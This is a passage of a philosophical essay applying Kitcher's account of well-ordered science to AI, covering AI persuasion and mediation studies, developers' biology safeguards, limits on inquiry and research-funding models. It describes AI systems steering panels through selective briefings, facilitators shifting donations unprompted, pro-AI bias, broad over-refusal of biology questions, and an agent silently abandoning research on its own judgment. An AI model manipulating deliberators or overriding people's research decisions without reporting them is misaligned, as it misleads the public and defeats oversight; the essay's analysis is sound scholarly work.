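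If people can delegate, though, they could presumably vote to fund whatever a reliable model predicted they would choose, and review the arrangement every four years. The agenda would then get its authority from their vote. For major priorities, Heidari and Mohseni would also want people to set the standards for judging an AI's proposals, to be able to state their reasons for endorsing the ones they adopt, and to keep real authority to reject any of them. These conditions are sensible, but the analogy with elections does not establish them all. Elected governments delegate important decisions to central banks, for example, and most voters could not give the reasons for a change in interest rates.

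The other part of the argument is that people form their values through deliberation. Suppose the residents of a town do not want to pay for research on a parasite in their river, but a model correctly predicts that they would after a month of discussion. If officials fund the research without the discussion, the residents will not have the reasons that would have led them to support it, and they may cancel it at the first setback. Kitcher had a similar worry about support for the genome project. But the discussion would delay the research by a month, and someone who catches the parasite in that time gains nothing from the residents' better understanding of their values. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human direction can be slow and that narrow interests can capture it.

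Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to keep real deliberation, because people would need it to test a model's forecasts. Nobody can observe the ideal verdict, so the best available test is to compare the forecasts with what real groups decide after careful discussion. People would have to repeat the test, since their values change as research gives them new things to care about, and a model that passed once might fail ten years later. A society that used forecasts to set its research agenda would therefore still need some of the discussions that the forecasts were meant to replace.

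## The power of those who inform the deliberators

People who discuss research priorities, whether to set an agenda or to test a forecast of one, seldom know the science beforehand. Kitcher's deliberators have to learn from others what research could do for them. The people who inform them can change the result of the vote without voting themselves.

### Five ways to steer a panel

Suppose a panel of citizens has money for malaria research, and a team of advisers briefs them. The advisers can influence the outcome at five points:

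1. Which lines of research they list. If they present vaccines, drugs and bed nets but leave out draining the pools where mosquitoes breed, nobody will vote for drainage.
2. How they describe significance. They can present the parasite's surface proteins as a step towards a vaccine or as a puzzle about evolution. Both descriptions may be true, but they appeal to different people.
3. Which probabilities they report. In the earlier example of the arbitrator's choice, advisers could decide whether project A got its money by quoting only one end of the range from 0.2 to 0.3.
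4. Whom they treat as an expert.
5. How they word the group's view. "We want fewer deaths" and "We want fewer deaths among children" could lead to different projects, even if everyone in the room would accept either sentence.

The choice of experts is the hardest of these to check. In Kitcher's chains of deference, each group of experts points to a more specialised one. Suppose the scientists at the start of a chain can pass a question about malaria to either molecular biologists or ecologists. The molecular biologists defer to vaccine specialists, who give a new vaccine a 40% chance of success. The ecologists defer to people who have run vaccination campaigns in villages, who give it 15%. Whoever chooses between the two fields largely settles the estimate without mentioning a number. The deliberators can't easily object, because they deferred to avoid judging such things themselves.

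Kitcher's record of how many deliberators would rely on each group helps only if somebody reports the groups' past performance fairly, and a new kind of research may have no track record. Kitcher also disqualifies experts with a personal stake. He admits in a footnote that everyone competent to judge a real project may have an interest in it, but says that for his purposes we can imagine equally knowledgeable experts with no stake. Imagined experts are enough to define the ideal, but an actual panel may have to rely on experts who have a stake.

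### What Congress heard about the genome project

The campaign for the Human Genome Project, which set out to map and sequence human DNA, shows how much it can matter how people describe a project's significance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, the US Department of Energy first pushed for a large project, and a senator introduced a bill partly to help the national weapons laboratories. A critic writing in The Scientist thought the idea appealed to politicians because it was as definite and visible as putting a man on the moon and promised large health benefits.

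Kitcher reports that when supporters told Congress about the medical benefits, people took them to mean that treatments were close. There were already reasons for doubt. When Kitcher wrote in 2001, scientists had known the molecular details of sickle-cell anaemia for half a century, but this had not led to a successful way of tackling the disease. For cystic fibrosis, genetic knowledge had brought quicker diagnosis and fewer crises, but no cure.

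Nobody pointed out to Congress that the first results would be genetic tests, often for conditions doctors could do little about. The tests would create a risk of discrimination and give some patients painful news they could not act on, and more prenatal testing would probably mean more abortions.

Most of the scientists cared more about basic biology. They expected sequencing, especially of selected nonhuman organisms, to help biologists answer large questions about physiology, development and evolution, with medical benefits to follow much later. Kitcher compares this to the strategy of early geneticists, who worked on convenient organisms before tackling human disease. He thinks it was a good strategy and that well-informed citizens might well have approved it.

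Kitcher calls this the problem of false consciousness. A research agenda may match what most people would want if they were informed, while its public justification misrepresents it to suit what they want now. This matters even if the right research gets done, because the agenda was right partly by luck, and the same exaggeration could have won money for a worse project. Kitcher adds that the misleading reasons still have effects after the vote. Scientists who have promised cures are pressed to produce quick solutions, and people who expect cures soon see little need to prepare for the tests that will actually arrive. The genome project did set aside a small share of its funds to study its ethical, legal and social consequences, which led to sensible proposals. But Kitcher complains that more than a decade after the project began, virtually nothing had been done about harms that were easy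 to foresee.

Kitcher concedes that false consciousness can lead to a better outcome than honesty if the public would otherwise reject good research out of ignorance. The superconducting supercollider shows why scientists might be tempted to be less than honest. The physicists gave Congress the same reasons they gave one another, and they lost. The accelerator's much higher price may have been the cause rather than their candour, but a scientist comparing the two campaigns could easily conclude that it is better not to be candid.

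### An AI as the informant

An AI system could do all five of the advisers' jobs and brief each panel member separately. The best evidence of how much it might sway them is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured each group's effect against a neutral chat about something non-political:

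| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

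AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

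Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. This decline would do little to protect a panel that voted on the afternoon of the briefing. The panel could vote again some months later and look into any large change, although by then its members might have forgotten accurate information too.

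Tutoring is supposed to change what deliberators want, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Someone who learns that a dull-sounding protein may lead to a vaccine ought to value it more. One way to test for manipulation would be to have the same system brief one group in favour of the protein and another in favour of bed nets. If each group ended up preferring whatever the system had argued for, their preferences would reflect the system's instructions more than the research.

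The experiments do not settle how an AI would affect research priorities. The AI was told to persuade, whereas an adviser might be told to inform. Participants were paid online volunteers who judged one proposal at a time rather than dividing a budget among many projects. Their partners were strangers, so a scientist whom the panel already trusted might do better than the human debaters did. But the AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, so it might also be larger on subjects most people know very little about, such as gene-silencing proteins.

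### AI that words the group's view

Another line of research tests AI as a mediator. In 2024, a team mostly at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then counts the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winner. Members criticise it, and the system drafts and ranks revised versions.

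Participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterward than before. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a modest margin, with a little over 56% of participants preferring the AI's statements. The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, and the revised drafts gave minority opinions extra weight.

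Whoever designs such a system has to choose a rule for combining preferences, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose that in a group of five, three members rate statement P at 9 out of 10 and two rate it at 2, while all five rate statement Q at 6. If the system adds up the ratings, P wins by 31 to 30, but if it protects the least satisfied member, Q wins. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine experimented with both kinds of rule. Neither is neutral, and the members would see only a reasonable-sounding statement, not the rule that selected it.

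Ordinary language models have a different weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 of them on 3,000 written opinions about public questions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority views. This could do particular harm in Kitcher's procedure. Kitcher says that if deliberators know a minority considers a research method wrong, they may value the result less or pay extra for a method that everybody accepts. They can't do either if the summary leaves out the objection.

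*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to setting a research budget. Groups of three divided money among charities before and after a five-minute discussion, and their choices determined where $7,200 in real donations went. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion and one with an AI that looked for common failures, such as agreeing too soon.

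The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one AI and 3.8 points less with the other than without a facilitator. Nobody had told either AI to disfavour it. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the AI made members' unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone, although the imbalance in who spoke did not change.

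The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and the study did not test human facilitators, who might also have shifted the money. The study does show that people's satisfaction with a discussion is a poor test of whether the facilitator steered it. A shift of 5.5 percentage points in a $100 million research budget would move $5.5 million.

AI facilitators can also bring out information that group members already have. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups a problem in which each member knew only some of the relevant facts. An AI facilitator got the groups to share more of these facts, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final decision. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a later experiment with 414 people, in which an AI that facilitated the whole group did best at bringing out facts about the strongest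 candidate. In half of those groups, at least two of the three members ended up with access to information about all of the candidate's exceptional qualities.

These problems had a correct answer that the members could reach by pooling what they knew. Research priorities often have no such answer, and the panel may not have the relevant facts. The Habermas Machine does not supply those facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. The persuasion experiments are therefore relevant to how an AI might brief a panel, and the mediation experiments are relevant to how it might word the panel's view, but none of them followed a group from its briefing to a decision on a research budget.

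### Possible remedies

A panel could hear rival briefings from independent AI systems. This should expose some errors, since a system that argues for bed nets has reason to question an optimistic estimate for a vaccine. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant one partner at a time, so their results do not show whether the effects of equally persuasive opponents would cancel each other out. They also warn that even if both sides have equally good AI, the companies that supply it gain power, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

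Systems from different companies may share a slant too. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked suggestions about what to study, where to invest, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. Options involving AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often they should appear, so this alone does not prove bias. But changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%, while the actual difference between matched jobs was under 3%. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI. If the same slant affected their research advice, a panel that consulted several models might get AI drug discovery as a suggestion from every one and take their agreement as confirmation.

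A simpler rule would limit each briefing to the length and pace of a human one and give every project the same space. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that this would remove much of the AI's persuasive advantage. The rule would also leave the panel with less information, so members should be able to ask for more.

Advisers could also disclose the significance graph and the probabilities behind their recommendations. A critic could then see that the advisers had quoted 0.3 from a range of 0.2 to 0.3, or that they had drawn no arrow from malaria prevention to drainage. The panel would have trouble noticing a missing arrow, so outside experts would need access too. Labelling a briefing as AI-generated would not be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

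Kitcher requires experts to be disinterested, which seems easier for an AI because it has no laboratory to fund or career to advance. But its supplier may have a stake, since a company that sells AI to scientists would gain if the panel favoured research that uses a lot of AI.

Letting citizens add options is the most direct way to address omissions from the list. Online platforms such as Pol.is already let participants submit statements for others to vote on, as Tessler and colleagues describe. A parent whose apartment contains lead paint might propose the removal programme that the genome project's supporters never mentioned. But citizens can't propose research they have never heard of, and somebody would still have to estimate each proposal's chance of success. AI can combine thousands of contributions, but participants still have to find time to read and respond, as *Habermolt* (2026)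 notes.

AI might stand in for people who are absent from a discussion. *The Empty Chair* (2025) explores a tool that invents characters to raise missing perspectives. It also cites evidence that language models are worse at representing minority views and often caricature them, so the tool may be least reliable for the people a panel is most likely to overlook.

### Human experts have stakes too

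The fair comparison for an AI informant is with real human informants, not the imaginary experts in Kitcher's footnote. The genome project's advocates included a government department that wanted a large programme and biologists who wanted the data. Critics could speak, but Mervis's *On Capitol Hill* describes a Senate hearing on the project at which a prominent senator attacked one of them. People are not clearly more accurate than AI either. In the persuasion experiments, some AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

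An AI is also easier to test than a professor or the witnesses who testified before Congress. Researchers can ask it for the same briefing a hundred times, reverse the order of the projects, tell it to defend the opposite view, and count what it leaves out each time.

The case for human experts is that there are many of them and their biases differ. Suppose 20 experts each misjudge a project's value by 5 points, some too high and some too low at random. Their average will typically be wrong by only about 1 point. If all 20 panels in a country take advice from one AI system that is wrong by 5 points, every panel will make the same mistake. But human biases are not random. Most geneticists stood to gain from more money for genetics, and averaging their opinions would not have removed this bias.

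A panel could therefore use AI and human informants to check each other. In 1990, Congress could have learned from an AI that tests would come long before cures, and from a genetic counsellor what happens to families who get the results. This check would fail if the project's promoters had also written the AI's instructions.

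## Limits on free inquiry and research an AI should decline

A panel with accurate and balanced briefings could still choose research that nobody ought to do. Sometimes the method is the problem. If a team infected people with malaria without their consent, it would wrong those people however many lives the results saved. The team might be able to answer the same question with volunteers, so the question can stay on the agenda. In other cases, people have reason not to pursue a question by any method, because others will probably misuse the results.

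Kitcher bases limits on research methods on rights, such as a person's right to refuse to take part in an experiment. His ideal deliberators set these limits along with the agenda, though he says little about them, according to the review in Issues in Science and Technology. He says much more about his argument that scientists should leave some questions alone. He first made that argument in the journal Noûs in 1997, and Eigi (2012), in *Two Millian Arguments*, notes that he later included it in his discussion of well-ordered science.

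### Research that does harm whatever it finds

In the mid-1970s, a group of scholars attacked the biologist E. O. Wilson's book *Sociobiology*, which they took to imply that present sex roles and social inequalities were inevitable. They called these conclusions unwarranted and politically dangerous. Wilson disavowed many of the conclusions and accused his critics of threatening free inquiry, and they quickly denied it. Kitcher asks what the critics could have said if they had instead questioned whether free inquiry should always outweigh other values.

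He imagines a society in which one group is worse off, partly because people used to believe that its members were naturally unsuited to certain roles. Few people say this in public any more, but many still half believe it. Kitcher argues that scientists ought not to investigate whether the old belief is true if five conditions hold:

1. If people take the evidence to support the belief, attitudes towards the group will get worse. If they take it to refute the belief, attitudes will hardly improve.
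2. Worse attitudes will harm the group, for example because governments cut programmes that help it, and the research will not help the group in any other way.
3. People tend to give the belief more credence than the evidence warrants.
4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful reader would put the chance that the belief is true at about 50%.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this indecisive evidence as near proof.

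Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that people will read the results as support for the belief, at a cost to the group of 10, and a 0.2 chance that they will read them as a refutation, for a gain of 1. The expected effect on the group is:

0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 1 = −7.8

The exact probability matters little, since the expected effect is negative whenever the chance of a harmful reading is above 1 in 11. The two asymmetries matter much more, because the expected effect would be zero if a refutation did as much good as support did harm and each reading were equally likely.

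The sum leaves out everyone outside the group, including anyone curious about the answer. Kitcher defends this by saying that we should not do things expected to make the worst-off people even worse off. Condition 4 also means that curious people would probably learn very little.

He thinks some research on differences between the sexes and between races meets all five conditions. For the last three, he cites the history of such research since the nineteenth century, when scientists compared the skulls of different groups. One theory of natural inequality after another won wide acceptance until painstaking work showed that the evidence did not support it. His case for the first two conditions is weaker. He admits that showing they hold would take detailed sociological work, and the cost of 10 in the example depends on them.

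### Mill's case for free inquiry

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill gives four reasons to let people express unpopular opinions. The accepted opinion may be wrong. An opinion that is mostly wrong may still contain some truth that others have missed. People who never hear their beliefs challenged come to hold them as prejudices, and may eventually forget what they mean.

Kitcher thinks these reasons apply mainly to the beliefs people live by, such as religious ones. Mill wanted open debate because it helps people decide what is good for them and pursue it in their own way. Research that persuades a group's members, or everyone around them, that the group is inferior makes this harder for them. So Mill's concern for freedom can count against an inquiry. Kitcher compares such research to racial abuse, which often drives its targets out of a discussion instead of inviting them to reply.

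A defender of free inquiry could say that even if a few projects do harm, a society that stops them will end up stopping valuable ones too. Kitcher answers that scientists could give up only the clearly harmful projects and otherwise give free inquiry the benefit of the doubt. This works only if people can recognise the clear cases, and those deciding may be biased.

Another defence is that the same argument would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher replies that they opposed what almost everyone in their societies believed, so people were biased against their conclusions. Someone who claims to have found natural inequalities today contradicts what people say in public but agrees with what many privately suspect.

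Kitcher also thinks the duty to protect people who are already badly off is less controversial than any duty scientists may have to seek the truth. He argues that respecting rights imposes burdens, which must be shared fairly, so nobody has a right to pursue inquiry that unfairly burdens the disadvantaged.

### Why Kitcher opposes a ban

Kitcher concludes that scientists should refrain from this research, but he opposes a legal ban. If a government banned research on race and intelligence, many people would infer that it was hiding an unwelcome truth. A child who asked about the ban might hear that everyone knows what the research would show. People would then believe more firmly in inequality, without any new evidence. Kitcher expects withdrawing public money to backfire in the same way.

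He can therefore only appeal to scientists' consciences, and he doubts that this will work. Those attracted to the research are likely to think that earlier failures were exaggerated or that new methods have solved the problem, and they can win a large audience by defending "unpopular" views. He hopes instead that people will study when open debate leads to the truth.

In *Why Scholars Won't Research Group Differences*, Mercer reads Kitcher's 1997 paper and 2011 book as also calling on universities to actively discourage this research. That reading is hard to reconcile with the 2001 chapter, in which Kitcher says his argument cannot support public discouragement.

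Other critics reject the argument for restraint itself. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* contends that some of the argument's key premises are unconvincing. *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* argues that a scientific community with diverse interests and assumptions can avoid accepting a hypothesis just because it suits somebody. Diversity would probably help with bias among scientists, but Kitcher also worries about voters and officials, who may never hear what other scientists thought of the work.

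*The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement* describes Kitcher as holding that researchers must refrain from the research whatever results they expect. This is slightly too strong, because he accepts that evidence for equality could be clear enough to overcome the bias. Aikin and Talisse find his proposal inadequate and instead offer norms for communicating controversial findings. Communication is a sensible place to intervene, since in Kitcher's account much of the harm comes from people overrating what they hear. But the same researchers who Kitcher thinks are tempted by a large audience would have to follow the norms.

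### What AI developers restrict

AI developers mostly restrict other kinds of research, such as work on weapons. Unlike a false belief about a group, which can still hurt its members, instructions for a weapon are dangerous only if they work. Kitcher's objection to bans is also weaker for this research, because restricting it does not encourage prejudice against anyone.

In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks, OpenAI decided to treat the system as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which meant adding safeguards such as automated monitoring of conversations. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution.

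Anthropic (2026) uses two thresholds in the model summaries on its Transparency Hub. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons of these kinds. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It still restricts the model's use for dual-use research biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. It applies narrower safeguards to two less capable models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

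Experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that users outside the field did not notice. A system with these faults is bad at both science and weapons design, so if developers give AI better research taste, they may have to restrict more of what it does.

Restrictions on an AI can be broad. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A classifier, which is a separate AI system, looked for these questions and passed them to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of this.

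In August 2026, Anthropic said that a more precise classifier had cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test or help a doctor, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch. The company argues that good and bad uses are often hard to tell apart. For example, researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

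The restrictions depend on who is asking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Life scientists can use Mythos for professional research only if accepted into a programme Anthropic developed with the US government.

### Scientists who decline together

Human scientists have also agreed not to do some research. Many molecules in living things could have a left-handed or right-handed form, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in Science, that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders not pay for attempts. Researchers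 held follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. It is hard to decide which steps towards a mirror bacterium to restrict, because mirror molecules on their own may make useful drugs.

Kitcher doubted that scientists would restrain themselves, but he was writing about research that can reward them for appealing to a popular prejudice. Creating mirror life would not bring that reward, and its creators would share the danger.

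Scientists have good reason to act together, because one scientist who declines achieves little if others can do the work. Suppose 100 laboratories could each create a dangerous organism, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 87%. If they all needed the same AI system for an essential step, they would all be stopped if it refused.

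If an AI model mistakenly refuses a line of research for all its users, it would stop every team that depends on it. When human teams decide separately, 99 can wrongly reject a promising vaccine and the hundredth can still develop it.

Users can sometimes switch to another model, so a refusal matters most when no rival is as capable. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". For the same reason, honest researchers lose most when the best model refuses. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and Anthropic reports that nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests by outside organisations, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%.

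A refusal that covers millions of users is more like an official ban than a private act of conscience. If a model refused to discuss the research on group differences that worried Kitcher, users might infer that it was hiding the truth, just as they would with a ban. By his reasoning, the model would do better to explain how weak the evidence is and how earlier claims failed. Anthropic seems to agree about discussion, since its honesty tests treat dodging sensitive political or social questions as misleading users. An agent asked to carry out a new study is in a harder position. It could state Kitcher's objection and leave the decision to an accountable person, though that person may have the bias he describes.

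### The cost of refusing too much

Anthropic accepted many false alarms on Fable 5 because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. Whether this was reasonable depends on quantities nobody knows well. Suppose users ask a million harmless biology questions, and lose 0.2 points each time a broad filter blocks one and a weaker model answers instead. Blocking them all loses 200,000 points. If this also removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy 100 million points, it prevents an expected loss of a million, so the broad filter is worth having.

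If a filter blocked 85% fewer of these questions, users would lose only 30,000 points. It would be plainly better than the old filter if it caught every dangerous request the old one did. But if it let through a fifth of the risk, it would give up 200,000 points of protection to spare users a loss of 170,000. Developers therefore need to measure what a narrower filter misses as well as how many complaints it prevents.

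The losses are also unequal. A restriction on virology affects research on infectious diseases, many of which do the most harm in poor countries. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to include international partners. A team in Nairobi studying a neglected virus would have had to use a weaker model. So Kitcher's concern for the worst-off can be a reason against a refusal as well as for one.

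### Who should write the list

Developers know what their models can do and can change a filter within weeks. But they suffer only part of the harm if a refusal delays a cure, and they may fear losing customers if their models refuse too often. Since AI companies now do science themselves, a developer could end up restricting research that competes with its own.

Funders can refuse to pay for a project, as the scientists asked them to do with mirror life, but this does not stop researchers who have other funding. A state can bind everyone within its borders. The US government went further when it banned the export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after finding a way around their safeguards. The ban was later lifted amid reports of additional safeguards, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. A state is more accountable to its citizens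 than a company is, but foreign patients who need the research cannot vote in its elections.

A citizens' panel could consider the patients affected by delays to medical research and decide how much delay is acceptable for a given reduction in risk. But it could not study every dangerous detail, and publishing the details might help the people it wants to stop. Developers could then set the specific limits in each field, with outside experts to check them and hear appeals from researchers. The state would have to enforce the most important limits, since a developer that followed them voluntarily could lose users to one that did not.

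### Whether declining is a judgment of significance

An AI can decline to help with research because of its method without judging its significance. For example, it can refuse to help with an experiment on people who have not consented without knowing how important the research question is, because those people's right to refuse does not depend on the question's importance.

Deciding whether to decline a research question means weighing its significance against the resources needed to investigate it and the harm that could result. If research on a virus is too dangerous, what people would learn from it is not worth the risk. Scientists cannot avoid this comparison by saying that they only want to understand the virus. Kitcher calls that defence the myth of purity, because research with no practical aim is still open to moral criticism.

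It matters who decides whether knowledge is worth the danger. Anthropic's classifier follows rules that people wrote after consulting experts, so those people made most of the judgment, even when the classifier applies the rules badly. Others can read the rules, object to them and have them changed. When an agent abandons a line of research because it considers the likely knowledge not worth the danger, it makes the judgment itself. If it doesn't report the decision, people may never learn that the research question existed.

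## Funding people or funding missions as models for delegation to AI

Legislatures that fund science already delegate most decisions about which questions are worth pursuing, because they cannot compare thousands of projects. People might delegate the same judgment to an AI system. In investigator-initiated funding, a researcher proposes a question and other scientists decide whether it deserves the money. In mission-directed funding, the sponsor sets a goal, such as a working malaria vaccine, and managers choose the projects that seem most likely to reach it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds research this way.

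An AI system could replace the researcher who proposes questions or the manager who selects projects. How well each arrangement works with people therefore gives some indication of what an AI could do in it and what might go wrong.

### The case for letting researchers choose

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. If each works alone on a copy of the whole puzzle, the group will hardly do better than its best member. They do much better working on one puzzle in sight of one another, because each can respond to every piece the others place. A director who told everyone what to do would limit the group to the moves that one person could spot.

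In Polanyi's view, scientists coordinate in the same way by reading one another's results. Each picks a problem that is neither too easy nor too hard, and other scientists judge the work by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Scientific value depends partly on how interesting the subject is. Polanyi thinks living things are much more interesting than the inanimate things physicists study, but he thinks physics makes up for this with its accuracy and wide scope.

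No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge some neighbouring fields. Chains of overlapping expertise therefore connect astronomy to medicine, and Polanyi thinks they keep standards roughly equal across science. Funders can then move money from fields where it produces little of merit to fields where it would produce more.

Polanyi also thinks that nobody can steer science towards useful results. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he writes. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

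The example supports only part of Polanyi's argument. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb, but the people who built it were on a mission with a goal set by their government, and much of the physics they used came from curiosity-driven research. Polanyi says he is setting aside the large amount of research done in industrial and government laboratories, so his argument is about academic science.

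Polanyi's best evidence against central planning comes from an attempt at it that he took part in. In 1945, the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One recommendation was for a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry, ever brought it to his notice. He takes this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. But the committees that drew up the lists had no money to spend and no power over the universities, so their failure is weak evidence about a funder that has both.

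The jigsaw also leaves out the choice that most concerns Kitcher, which is deciding which puzzles are worth finishing. The helpers already have their puzzle, but a society has to choose, and scientists may not be interested in what the people who pay for the work want to know. Polanyi argues that the public shares scientists' curiosity, and points to newspaper coverage of astronomy. That is a fair point about astronomy, but it does not show that scientists would choose the medical research that patients need.

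### Who controls the money

Vannevar Bush, who led the US government's wartime science agency, made the best-known political case for leaving scientists in charge. His 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, justified this by benefits that taxpayers would value. *Public Value Science*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes his claim that without scientific progress the nation's health would deteriorate and there would be no hope of more jobs or a higher standard of living.

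Senator Harley Kilgore wanted the public to have more control over research. According to The Nation, he proposed a national research agency whose board would include two scientists and one representative each of labour, agriculture, consumers and industry. Vannevar Bush wanted an agency that protected scientists' power to set their own agenda. After six years of argument, Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, with a tiny budget and limited authority. Neither man got the agency he wanted, but Bush's report became the model for a policy that has mostly left scientists to govern science.

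If better health and more jobs justify the spending, Bush needs a reason to think that scientists who follow their own interests will produce them, and his argument lacks one. The review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology compares his argument to business executives' claim that the pursuit of profit is the only sure cure for poverty. People tend to doubt such arguments when another profession makes them. Kitcher is kinder to Bush than this comparison suggests. The Nation quotes him calling the report "a thoughtful and rightly influential brief for science".

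In Kitcher's terms, Bush wanted something close to internal elitism. A mission is usually external elitism, because scientists share control with their funders. Kitcher considers three arguments for leaving the public out, including sceptics' doubt that tutoring the public could work.

Optimists believe that funders will serve the public because they need its votes or its business. Kitcher replies that funders would at best serve people's untutored preferences, and may find it more profitable to change what people want than to provide it.

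Kitcher also doubts the remaining argument, that public involvement would drive away sponsors and talented scientists. Sponsors often pay to find out what the public wants, and brilliant people already spend their careers on projects that companies or governments have chosen.

The physicist David Goodstein, who reviewed Kitcher's book in American Scientist, calls himself "an unreconstructed internal elitist". He once discussed with Richard Feynman why some scientists keep making important discoveries while others with equal technical skill do not. Feynman decided that the successful ones chose problems whose solutions shed unexpected light on other problems. Goodstein calls this ability scientific good taste, and he believes that the present system, for all its faults, tends to find and fund people who have it.

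Taste of this kind is a good reason to let a skilled researcher choose among questions in a field. It is a weaker reason to let researchers decide how much funding the field should get, since a solution could clarify ten other problems that few people care about. *Varieties of Democracy in Science Policy* makes the compatible point that Kitcher's arguments against elitism do not show that every decision about science policy should be democratic. The public could set goals and budgets while scientists choose the questions.

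It is hard to tell which arrangement works best. Goodstein describes a 1998 report that defended the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by pointing to an unparalleled accumulation of knowledge about human biology. Kitcher responds that the NIH's funding was also unparalleled, and that without a control nobody can tell whether different priorities would have done more good. Goodstein replies that the history of science provides no control.

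Comparing funders that operate at the same time gives economists partial evidence about how much freedom to give researchers. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and lets investigators change direction, with similarly accomplished biologists on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and more fixed plans. The Howard Hughes group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, which supports giving good researchers more freedom. But citations measure what other scientists find useful, and the study compares two ways of funding investigators, so it does not show that either serves the public better than funding a mission would.

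### Spreading researchers over rival methods

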